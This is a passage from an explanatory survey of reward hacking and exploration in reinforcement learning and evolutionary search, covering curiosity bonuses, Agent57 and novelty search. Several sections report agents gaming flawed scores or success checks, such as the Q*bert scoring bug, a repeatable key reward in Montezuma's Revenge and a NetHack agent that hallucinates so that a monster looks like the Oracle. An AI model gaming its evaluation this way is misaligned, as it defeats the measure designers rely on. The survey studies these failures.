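Because similar exploits recur, Dharna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking "is not specific to a particular optimization algorithm". The cases support this, even without the doubtful pairing of Sims and Ha. Evolution and reinforcement learning have both exploited flawed scores (Sims's falling creatures and the CoastRunners boat) and flawed environments (the twitching swimmers and the box-surfing seekers). Hacking also occurs outside these two families. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), a tree search found an unknown bug in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Touching a certain platform while carrying a key used up the key and gave a reward, but the key later reappeared, so the search could repeat this forever. The researchers blocked the loop by checking the screen for that room whenever a reward arrived.

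But the collections don't show how often each method produces hacks. Lehman and colleagues chose their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and people don't submit runs in which nothing surprising happened. They leave measuring how common such surprises are to future work. The two collections are also not entirely independent, because Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organise both. Dharna and colleagues call reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone" to hacking, but they give no rates for it or for evolution.

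*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained two evolution strategies on eight Atari games, and is a rare case with some counts of how often an exploit was found. In Q*bert, one run found a bug that made the platforms blink after the first level and gave the player nearly a million points, when the previous record was about 24,000. The other two runs of the same algorithm did not find the bug, nor did any of the three runs of the other evolution strategy. Even the successful network triggered it in only about 8 of 30 test games. If two similar evolution strategies can differ this much, we can learn very little about how reinforcement learning and evolution differ from one example of each.

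Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their evolution strategy on the full Atari game score, whereas reinforcement learning researchers sometimes clip each reward to a small range. With the full score, the evolved agents favoured side activities that earned many points, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. A reinforcement learning agent trained on clipped rewards therefore differs from these agents in reward signal as well as optimiser.

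A single training run is a poor guide to how many exploits a reward contains, because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained a population of agents to find different ways to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. In one experiment, the agents found six exploits, similar to those that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours.

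### Does seeing only the total make evolution safer?

Evolution usually learns only from a trial's total score, which could protect it from some exploits. A reinforcement learner can strengthen the particular action that led to a stray reward, even if the rest of the episode went badly. In evolution, that reward matters only if it raises the trial's total score above those of its competitors, so random variation in scores may hide a small exploit.

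Reinforcement learning and evolution can differ on exploits that earn rewards repeatedly, because evolution normally adds up rewards without discounting them. In the earlier checkpoint example, a discount factor of 0.9 made finishing better than looping, but a genetic algorithm that added up rewards over 200 steps still selected the loop. The Q*bert bug is this type of exploit, since it keeps producing points until the time limit.

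Whether an algorithm keeps an exploit also depends on how it uses the total scores. A genetic algorithm that carries its best network forward unchanged can keep an exploit that only one network finds. In an evolution strategy that maximises the average score across slightly altered copies of a network, the exploit has to survive small changes to the weights. Suppose an exploit is worth 1,000,000 points but works in only one of every 100 copies, and the others score nothing. The average is 10,000, so an ordinary policy that reliably scores 20,000 has a higher average.

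Using ranks instead of raw scores further reduces the influence of an outlier. The algorithm that found the Q*bert bug moves its weights towards the best 50 of 798 variants. Under its weighting formula, the top variant contributes about 8% of the move, whether it leads by ten points or a million. The algorithm still found the bug, so ranking is at best a partial safeguard. To measure whether evolution hacks less overall, researchers would have to change only the optimiser and keep the reward and environment fixed, as some later experiments with language models do.

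## Sparse rewards, misleading rewards and curiosity bonuses

The exploits in the previous section depended on a flaw in the score or the environment. Training can also fail without such a flaw, because an agent's actions determine what it learns from. The agent may never find a sparse reward, and following a deceptive reward leads it away from the goal.

### A lock with 20 choices

Suppose a lock has 20 positions, and at each one the agent presses one of two buttons. The correct button moves the agent to the next position, and the wrong button ends the episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the lock and no other reward. This reward is correct, because the only way to maximise it is to open the lock every time.

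An agent that presses buttons at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. After 700,000 episodes, it has probably never received a reward. Until the first success, every return is zero, so REINFORCE doesn't change the weights. Evolution has the same problem. In a population of a thousand random networks, the chance that any of them opens the lock is about 0.1%. If none does, they all have the same fitness and selection is arbitrary.

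Now suppose the agent gets a small reward, 0.01, for giving up early by pressing the wrong button at the first position. Opening the lock is still by far the best outcome. But for an agent that plays at random, going on earns an average of (1/2)¹⁹, or about 0.000002, and giving up earns about 5,000 times as much, so on average training makes giving up more likely. Going on becomes the better choice only once the agent gets each of the other 19 choices right more than 78% of the time, and it can't practise them if it keeps leaving at the first. By the time it goes on in only one episode in 100, its chance of opening the lock has fallen to one in 52 million. A genetic algorithm goes wrong even faster. About half of its random networks give up at once and score 0.01, and the rest almost certainly score 0, so all the parents of the next generation are networks that give up.

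This is deception in the narrow sense, like the pit worth +5 in Jueng's grid, and the next section describes mazes that work the same way. Researchers use similar tasks as benchmarks. In one of them, "deep sea", the agent must make the correct move N times in a row to cross a grid of size N. The agents in *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (2019) solved grids larger than 20 only when they received a bonus for exploring. A penalty can also stop an agent from exploring. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports that in one small environment with a penalty, agents stayed at zero whatever kind of network they used, and that exploration bonuses got them learning again.

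### Counting visits

Reinforcement learning's usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching new or poorly predicted states. The agent trains on

r = e + βi

where e is the reward from the environment, i is the bonus and β sets how much the bonus counts. Unlike potential-based shaping, this gives no guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The hope is that the bonus fades as states become familiar, leaving the task's own reward in charge.

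The oldest version counts how often the agent has visited each state, N(s), and pays

i(s) = 1 / √N(s)

The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a state.

After 100 random episodes with the lock, the agent has been at the first position 100 times, the second about 50 times, the third about 25 times, and the seventh once or twice. With β at 1, the bonuses for the first three are 0.10, 0.14 and 0.20, and they keep rising along the correct path. A wrong press leads to a dead end about as unfamiliar as the next position, but only a right press gives access to the rarer positions beyond. An agent that follows the bonuses goes straight to the furthest position it has reached and needs only a few tries to get one position further. It could open the lock after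 hundreds of episodes instead of a million. The reward for giving up would not stop it, because the bonus for a state stays above 0.01 until the agent has been there 10,000 times.

Counting fails on a video game, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They train a model that assigns each screen a probability, based on the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. If these came from real counting, with N̂ sightings out of n̂, then

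ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.9, so the screen is nearly new. If it raises the probability only to 0.021, the pseudo-count is 19.6. Because the model generalises, a screen the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles familiar ones.

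Bellemare and colleagues tried this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves between rooms full of traps, collecting keys and treasure. Random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Most earlier agents averaged close to zero points. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and by 100 million frames one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points.

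### Prediction error and random network distillation

Another way to measure novelty is to have a network predict what will happen next and use its error as the bonus. The network improves on situations it has trained on, so large errors should mean unfamiliar ones. The best-known example, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module of 2017, compresses each state s into a short list of features, φ(s). A forward model F predicts the features of the next state, s′, from the present features and the action a. The bonus is

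i = ‖F(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

If the module were trained on this error alone, it could make prediction trivial by giving every state the same features. A third network is therefore trained to infer the agent's action from the features of two successive states, so the features must retain information about the effects of actions.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out that a prediction can be wrong for several reasons. The predictor may have seen too little similar data, which is the only reason that indicates novelty. But the outcome may also be random, the predictor may lack the information or capacity it needs, or its training may have gone badly. Random network distillation (RND) removes the randomness and the lack of information or capacity by giving the predictor an artificial problem. One network, f, has random weights that never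 change. A second network, f̂, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the first network's output, and the bonus is

i(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The output of f is meaningless, but it is always the same for the same screen, and a network like f̂ can in principle learn it. If f̂ learned to copy f everywhere, new states would lose their bonus too. Burda and colleagues tested for this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Its error on unseen examples of that digit was high when the training set had few examples of the digit, and fell as their number rose.

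The scores on Montezuma's Revenge show how much the choice of bonus mattered:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 |
| PPO with prediction error on the next state | 400 |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 3,700 |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 |
| Average human player | 4,753 |

The comparison with pseudo-counts is rough, because that agent used a different learning algorithm and much less training. Most of Burda's runs lasted about 2 billion frames, which is long enough for even an agent with no bonus to find the first few rewards by chance. In one RND run, from an experiment of 1.6 billion frames, the agent visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once, with a best score of 17,500.

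RND agents also explored well with no access to the game score, finding more than half the rooms. In one group of five such runs, four reached a best score of 6,700, because agents must collect keys and open doors to see new rooms, and both earn points. In these runs, Burda and colleagues counted the agent's future bonuses past "game over". Otherwise, an agent attempting a difficult jump towards an unseen room would have risked losing all its future bonuses by dying. Where they used the game's own reward, they counted it only up to "game over", so that an agent couldn't profit from collecting an easy reward near the start, dying on purpose and repeating.

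The bonus was not enough for long-range planning. The first level has six doors and four single-use keys, and its last room is behind two locked doors. To save two keys for them, the agent has to walk past two doors that are easier to find and would give an immediate reward. Those rewards work like the 0.01 for giving up at the lock, and the agent rarely passed them up. In Pitfall!, where positive rewards are even sparser, RND found none.

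Evolution can use the same signal. In *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search*, Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2023) add up the curiosity module's errors over an episode and include the total in the fitness of an evolution strategy. They argue that if the predictor learns faster than the agent explores, the bonus disappears and a reinforcement learner can explore only through random actions, whereas a population of varied policies covers more of a new area before the predictor is next trained. In their maze and robot tasks, more of the resulting policies found the reward than when reinforcement learning used the same bonus.

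### Agent57

The most thorough use of intrinsic reward on Atari is Agent57, which Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented as the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games. It builds on an earlier agent called Never Give Up, whose bonus combines two kinds of novelty:

i = i_episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor compares the current state with a memory of the episode so far. It drops quickly when the agent revisits similar states and recovers in the next episode. The second factor uses α, the RND measure of how new a state is across all of training. It can multiply the bonus by up to 5 but never reduces it, so the agent still has a reason to pass through familiar rooms on the way to new ones.

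Agent57 trains 32 policies at once. Some have a large bonus and a shorter horizon, while others have almost no bonus and a discount factor as high as 0.9999. Before each episode, a selection algorithm chooses a policy, favouring those with the highest recent game scores. The amount of exploration can therefore differ between games and change during training.

Keeping an exploring policy separate from a scoring policy matters because a bonus can change the task. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues show this in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares, where touching a coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best way to score is to go straight to the coin, but with a large enough exploration bonus, the best policy avoids the coin and visits every other square. Never Give Up used one network to estimate the value of both kinds of reward, and its scoring policy got worse as the bonus grew.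 Agent57 uses a separate network for each kind, which fixed the problem in the room. In the game Surround, where winning a round also cuts exploration short, the change raised the agent's score from random level to nearly optimal.

It is less clear how much of the result is due to curiosity. R2D2, an agent with no intrinsic reward, beat the human benchmark on 52 games, and on 54 once it could adjust its discount factor as Agent57 does. Never Give Up, which had a curiosity bonus, did so on only 51. The last game on which Agent57 passed the benchmark was Skiing, which is hard because the penalty for missed gates is long delayed, rather than because of exploration. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass it, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that needs far fewer frames. On Alien, the successor scored about 41,000 after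 200 million frames, whereas Agent57 scored about 3,000 after a billion and needed 90 billion to reach 253,000.

### Do bonuses help on other games?

Researchers often introduced a new bonus together with a better learning algorithm or longer training, and many reported success mainly on Montezuma's Revenge. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate the effect of the bonus. They separately added pseudo-counts, the curiosity module and RND to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action and otherwise takes the one it rates highest.

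On Montezuma's Revenge, the baseline did poorly, while the agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. The older pseudo-count method scored about 5,000 and matched the newer methods. On the other games that researchers consider hard to explore, the bonuses did not visibly differ from ε-greedy, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy clearly beat some of them. On easy games, pseudo-counts usually made the agent worse, while RND and the curiosity module matched ε-greedy.

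These tests put the bonuses at somewhat of a disadvantage. Taïga and colleagues tuned them only on Montezuma's Revenge, gave them a tenth of the training used in Burda's experiments, and left out parts of the RND method that had been important to its score, although those parts might have helped the other bonuses too. Still, whether a game needs a bonus seems to depend on the learner. On the game Venture, Burda's PPO agent scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with RND, but with Rainbow the bonuses made no visible difference. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) also reports that a later agent, DreamerV2, matched the curiosity module on Montezuma's Revenge with no explicit exploration method. The longer version of Taïga's study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), warns that good results on a single domain may have obscured the real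 pace of progress in exploration research.

The best bonus also varies by environment. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023), RND did well on Montezuma's Revenge and a bonus based only on the current episode did badly. In Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, the episodic bonus did best. Multiplying the two bonuses, much as Agent57 does, worked almost as well as RND on Montezuma's Revenge and gave results between the two on Habitat.

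### Noisy televisions and animated flowers

An intrinsic reward is also a proxy, because it measures surprise or unfamiliarity, while the designers want the agent to discover useful things. The standard example is the "noisy TV", in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors finds a television showing random static. The agent can never predict the next image, so the bonus never fades and the agent has no reason to leave.

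Burda and colleagues saw this in their experiments, which explains the score of 400 in the table. Their version of Montezuma's Revenge sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether its next move would take it into the next room. The agent with the prediction bonus learned to go back and forth between two rooms, where its error stayed high. RND avoids this problem because its predictor doesn't predict the next state. But once RND agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments remained rare in the agents' experience because they are dangerous and hard to reach.

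A bonus for unfamiliar screens can fail even if it involves no prediction. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red, a long role-playing game in which the player travels between towns. The program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it whenever a new screen differed enough from all of them. The agent soon left the starting room, as intended, but then stayed in a part of the first town with animated flowers, animated water and walking characters. The animations kept combining into screens that counted as new, so watching them was an easier source of reward than walking to the next town. Ten objects that each cycled independently through four images, for example, would produce about a million different screens.

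Whidden fixed this by requiring a screen to differ more before it counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The fix was easy because the cause was visible on the screen. However, a higher threshold might also ignore small changes that matter, such as a newly acquired item. Dharna and colleagues consider giving the agent a description of the scene instead of pixels, but suspect that it would then look for endless novelty in the descriptions. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) reports that agents trained on the same game often end up walking in loops or opening menus repeatedly, even with heavily engineered rewards. The system it presents detects and discourages both habits, and is designed only for early tasks such as leaving the house and winning the first battle.

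Visit counts are more resistant to noise, since the bonus for each repeated observation shrinks, but they are not immune. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a small environment with four possible observations, in which the agent can inspect something or keep a random display running. Over a long enough period, the pseudo-count bonus favours the display, because seeing one observation t times gives a total bonus of about 2√t, while dividing those steps evenly among four observations gives about 4√t. A prediction-error bonus also favours the display, and it keeps rewarding randomness that the agent already knows about.

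### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

Language models can provide a different kind of bonus, based on what is likely to be useful as well as what is new. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) applied this to NetHack, a game that displays short messages such as "The door opens." They showed pairs of these messages to the language model Llama 2 and asked which was better for the player. They then trained a reward model on its answers, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human comparisons. The agent's bonus for a message shrinks each time the message recurs in an episode.

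Agents trained on this bonus alone got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They also made progress on tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the task reward, with or without RND, never succeeded at these tasks. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the bonus works partly because it rewards steps such as opening a door before they lead to any success. This makes it similar to the ideal potential for reward shaping, which is an estimate of future success.

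The hardest task was finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations. With the bonus added to the task reward, the agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, according to Dharna and colleagues, though the 2023 paper puts it at about 30%. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched it play, they found it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the corpse causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other creatures, chosen at random. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success only tested whether a neighbouring character looked like the Oracle, so it gave the reward.

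The exploit was in the task's success check, not in the bonus, and agents trained on the task reward alone had not found it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards which produce acceptable behaviour separately can produce bad behaviour together. The term perhaps understates the flaw in the task reward, which had seemed harmless only because agents hardly ever earned it. Better exploration gave the agent the survival skills to reach that flaw. So even if weak agents have never cheated in an environment, stronger ones may, as in the traffic task, where only larger networks learned to block the slip road.

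When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. They also tried a version of the task that did not count success while the agent was hallucinating, and the agent still did well but succeeded less often.

### Exploration methods in 2026

Recent work mostly tries to get the benefits of seeking novelty without the distractions. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an external model called Jev the task description and the agent's history. In one version, Jev decides when the agent should explore. In another, it rates the novelty of an action, a state or a change of state, and the agent receives the rating as a bonus. Such a model could recognise that flowers are irrelevant to the task, but the paper acknowledges that these bonuses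 may change which policy is best. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of novelty bonuses in general.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* questions whether an agent should train on a bonus. The bonus changes as the agent explores, so the policy has to keep relearning what to pursue, which wastes experience. The paper instead uses the uncertainty estimate to guide a tree search towards new states. This has much in common with methods that store promising states and return to them. A later section covers those methods and the problems they address, detachment and derailment.

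Curiosity can also help reveal what an environment contains. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) rewards an agent for reaching screens that differ from those it has already seen, and reports that each run tends to learn a single route to one large bonus, such as entering a new map. Repeated runs from the same starting point with different settings produced a wider range of behaviours. Some used game mechanics that another model, trained to turn images and instructions into actions, did not know or could not perform reliably. Curiosity alone was not enough to finish the games.

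## Novelty search: evolution without a goal in its score

Most of the agents in the previous section received a curiosity bonus on top of the task's reward. Novelty search leaves the task out of the score and selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. In its best-known experiment, it evolved robots that solved a maze in 39 of 40 runs. The same algorithm succeeded in only three runs when it selected the robots that finished closest to the goal.

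### The stepping-stone argument

Selecting for a fitness score leads to the goal only if the intermediate steps also score well. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that they often don't, and that the problem gets worse as the goal gets more ambitious. For example, humans descend from flatworms, but selecting the most human-looking flatworms could not have produced humans.

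A more practical case is evolving two-legged robots to walk. The first robots all fall over, so a fitness function based on distance favours those that fall furthest. Walking requires swinging the legs back and forth, but a robot that begins to do this may fall sooner, and selection then discards it.

Lehman and Stanley's most interesting evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures. Users pick the images they like from a set, the program makes variations of those, and anyone can continue from a picture someone else published. Users have bred recognisable faces, cars and butterflies. The site stores every picture's ancestry, and the close ancestors of these images mostly look nothing like them. People chose the car's ancestors for other visual qualities. Users who set out to breed a particular kind of object often fail. When Woolley and Stanley set pictures from the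 site as targets for the same algorithm, it could not evolve them effectively.

Lehman and Stanley extend the argument to natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art, none of which has a single overall goal. They later expanded it into a book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). In *Desperately Searching for Something* (2022), Bowman and Grindrod agree with the wider claim that fixed objectives do damage in many areas of science and decision-making. They add that anyone who sets an objective in advance is limited to progress they can already foresee.

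The historical examples support the weaker conclusion that processes without an overall goal can produce remarkable things, but not that they will produce any particular thing. Picbreeder's users found a picture of a car, but that doesn't mean someone who needed a picture of a bicycle would have found one. Lehman and Stanley largely accept this. They suggest that a search can either reach a modest goal on purpose or discover many interesting things that nobody asked for, and that any search that aims at the most ambitious goals may be unable to reach them.

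The people in these examples also had goals. Picbreeder's users selected what they liked, and engineers usually know what they are trying to build. Lehman and Stanley describe technology and art as driven by many conflicting aims, which is closer to an argument for many objectives than for none.

### How the algorithm works

Lehman and Stanley, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, first described the algorithm in 2008. The designer begins by choosing a behaviour characterisation, which is a short list of numbers describing what a candidate did in its trial. For a robot in a maze, this can be the position where it finished. The algorithm compares each new behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k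 nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

novelty(x) = (1/k) [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The candidates with the highest novelty become parents. If a candidate's novelty is above a threshold, its behaviour also goes into the archive. A separate test checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, so that the search can stop, but this test doesn't affect which candidates become parents.

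Suppose the archive holds three endpoints, at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 3), and the goal is at (6, 1), behind a wall. Two new robots finish at (4, 1) and (0, 5). Lehman and Stanley used the 15 nearest neighbours and squared distances in their maze experiments. With squared distances and k = 2, the scores are:

| New endpoint | Squared distances to the archived endpoints | Novelty | Distance to the goal |
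|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 17, 1, 4 | (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 | 2.0 |
| (0, 5) | 25, 41, 20 | (20 + 25)/2 = 22.5 | 7.2 |

A fitness function based on distance to the goal would select the first robot, which is stuck at the wall. Novelty search selects the second. If the threshold is 6, only the second endpoint enters the archive. A later robot that finishes nearby, at (0, 4), then has a novelty of 8.5, but without the second robot it would have had 16.5. A region therefore becomes less rewarding as robots visit it, much as a state does under the visit-count bonus in the previous section. Unlike that bonus, novelty search gives one score to a whole trial and measures how far apart behaviours are.

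A huge number of different networks drive the robot into the same corner, and novelty search counts them all as one behaviour. It can therefore explore new behaviours without trying every network, which would be hopeless. Lehman and Stanley also used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. As a result, the search tends to try simple behaviours first, and more complex ones only when the simple ones are no longer new.

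### The maze experiments

The robot in the 2011 experiments had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. The medium-difficulty maze had dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, the robot had to pass through areas much further from the goal before reaching it. The fitness function was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. Lehman and Stanley gave both versions of NEAT the same settings, so only the signal differed. They also ran a version that chose parents at random.

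| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium: runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium: average evaluations to a solution | 18,274 | 56,334 | not given |
| Hard: runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with outer walls removed: runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

On the hard maze, selecting for fitness was no better than selecting at random. In a typical fitness run, the robots' endpoints clustered in the dead ends, while in novelty search they were spread more evenly through the maze. The fitness runs got stuck even though NEAT protects unusual networks from competition, so genetic diversity alone was not enough to get them out.

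The fitness function was a natural choice, but it guided the search poorly because straight-line distance doesn't account for walls, just as it didn't account for the lava in the earlier grid. A score based on the distance left to travel along the corridors would not have led the search into dead ends, but a designer can calculate that distance only by knowing the way through the maze. The experiment therefore shows that novelty search can beat a misleading score, but not that it would beat a well-informed one.

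When two outer walls of the maze were removed, novelty search fell from 39 successes in 40 runs to 5 in 100, as the last row of the table shows. A robot could now drive out into empty space, where any slight change of direction led to a new endpoint. It could be novel without learning anything about mazes, much as the Pokémon agent could find new screens by watching flowers. Novelty search's success in the closed maze therefore depended heavily on the walls, which ruled out the easiest kinds of novelty. Lehman and Stanley point out that selecting for fitness did no better in the open maze, so it was not a useful alternative.

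Two mazes are a small sample, and Lehman and Stanley designed both to be deceptive. For *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they generated 360 mazes at random, with shortest routes of 10 to 100 steps, and evolved small programs instead of neural networks. They ran novelty search, fitness-based selection and random selection ten times each on every maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the other two methods and benefited more from extra generations. All three did worse as the shortest route got longer, and none reliably solved many mazes with routes longer than 80 steps.

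### Which differences should count

The characterisation determines which behaviours count as similar, so Lehman and Stanley used the closed hard maze to test how much the choice of characterisation matters. They first replaced the robot's final position with positions recorded up to 200 times during the trial, which gives a list of up to 400 numbers. The search solved the maze about as quickly as before, even though different routes to the same place now counted as different behaviours.

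Then they made the measure of behaviour coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all endpoints in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two up to a grid so fine that it made almost no difference, with 40 runs each. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. The search was slowest with the four-by-four grid, which distinguishes just 16 behaviours, and took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the usual number. Of the 960 runs, only four failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations, but that limit was twice the one in the main experiment, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

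Novelty search did badly when it characterised behaviour by the fitness score itself. It counted two robots as alike if they finished at the same distance from the goal, and it solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. By this measure, a robot in a dead end five units from the goal is the same as one five units away on the correct route. If the first robot is already in the archive, the second gets little credit for reaching a useful place. A coarse grid avoids this because it merges only neighbouring places. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviours is harmful when it hides a stepping stone. This is plausible, but it is hard for a designer to check in advance whether merging will hide one. In the same year, Kistemaker and Whiteson wrote in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* that the factors behind the method's performance were still poorly understood, despite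 substantial evidence that it could overcome deception.

### Walking on two legs

In Lehman and Stanley's second, harder task, a simulated robot with two legs and no torso had 15 seconds to get as far as possible from its starting point. Its network received only two inputs, which showed whether each foot was touching the ground. Most earlier researchers had made this kind of task easier by building in symmetry or a rhythm, but Lehman and Stanley did neither. The fitness function was the square of the distance travelled, and the characterisation was the position of the robot's centre of mass, recorded once a second.

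| Result over 50 runs | Novelty | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the best walker in each run | 4.04 m | 2.88 m |
| Furthest distance in any run | 13.7 m | 6.8 m |
| Average number of connections in the best network | 88 | 273 |

About 80% of the novelty runs found a gait in which the legs swung back and forth. More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on a robot that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search's average advantage was modest compared with the variation between its runs (a standard deviation of 2.57 metres), but only three of the 50 fitness runs produced a robot that travelled more than 4 metres.

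Lehman and Stanley take the smaller networks as a sign that novelty search builds up complexity more efficiently. They found the same pattern on the medium maze, where solutions averaged 25 connections with novelty and 67 with fitness. A simpler explanation for the maze result is that NEAT adds connections over time, and novelty search reached its solutions in a third as many evaluations. This explains the walking result less well, because that search had no target that would end a run early.

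In this task, novelty is also closely related to the objective. The robot stands on open ground, so once the archive contains plenty of falls near the start, the best way to produce a new behavior is to go further. Squaring the offsets makes long distances count for even more. The open maze also had unlimited room, but driving far away was useless there, while travelling far is the aim of the walking task. The walking experiment is good evidence that novelty can be a less deceptive guide than distance, but it's weaker evidence that a search can succeed with a signal unrelated to its goal.

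### Is the objective really gone?

Novelty search removes the goal from the score that selects parents, but not from the rest of the experiment. Lehman and Stanley described each maze robot by its final position because the task was to reach a position. The robot's sensors also pointed towards the goal, and somebody still had to write the test for success. In their 2008 paper, Lehman and Stanley say they don't mean to imply that novelty search is easier to set up than a search with an objective.

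Novelty search therefore addresses deception but not misspecification. If the test for success is wrong, the search will stop at the first behaviour that passes it, even if that behaviour isn't what the designers wanted. Hallucinating agents could pass the test for finding the Oracle in NetHack, and that test would be just as faulty here. Novelty search creates less pressure towards such exploits, because a candidate that passes the test gets no extra offspring. But it also tries thousands of deliberately varied behaviours, any of which might wrongly pass the test. This problem hardly arose in the maze and walking experiments, because they tested positions in a simulator.

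Lehman and Stanley answer the common objection that novelty is itself an objective because the algorithm maximises it. They reply that an objective, as the field uses the word, describes where in the search space the search should go. Novelty favours no particular part of the space, because it depends on what the search has already found. The search can't stay stuck at a high-scoring behaviour, because the score falls as candidates gather around it. In the worked example, the score for finishing at (0, 4) fell from 16.5 to 8.5 without any change in the behaviour.

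Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues for looking at the archive as a whole instead of at single behaviours. Although a single behaviour has no fixed value, the archive has something like a goal, which is to cover the space without large gaps or crowding. The absence of large gaps is formalised as an ε-cover, a set of points such that every place in the space is within a distance ε of at least one of them. The absence of crowding is formalised as an ε-packing, a set whose points are all more than 2ε apart.

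Wiegand ran a simplified novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space to test whether it kept finding new areas. In all the versions with a separate population, coverage stopped improving within 500 generations, and the points the algorithm kept adding to the archive only filled in the area it had already explored. Coverage took longer to level off in the version that drew its parents straight from the archive. These results are evidence against the claim that novelty search keeps diverging, though the populations were tiny (between 2 and 16 parents) and the algorithm compared candidates' genes, not their behaviour. Wiegand also describes estimating the packing from the largest distance between archived points, but the definition of packing depends on the smallest.

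Bowman and Grindrod agree that the search has "meta-objectives" of reaching far across the space and leaving no large holes. They show that these become very hard to satisfy in spaces with many dimensions. In six dimensions, an archive grown one random point at a time had a packing density of about 0.005, compared with a best possible density of 0.37. Even a plain rectangular grid had a density of 0.039.

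This may not conflict with Lehman and Stanley's results for a maze robot described with 400 numbers. Those numbers are far from independent, because a robot can't jump from one end of the maze to the other. Its possible routes are therefore probably confined to a tiny part of the 400-dimensional space, while Bowman and Grindrod's spaces have no such restrictions.

I think the signal's effect on the search matters more than the argument over the word "objective". A fixed fitness function can hold a search in a dead end indefinitely. Rewarding novelty can't trap a search in the same way, but it can keep the search exploring a region where nothing useful happens.

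### Random search in the space of behaviours

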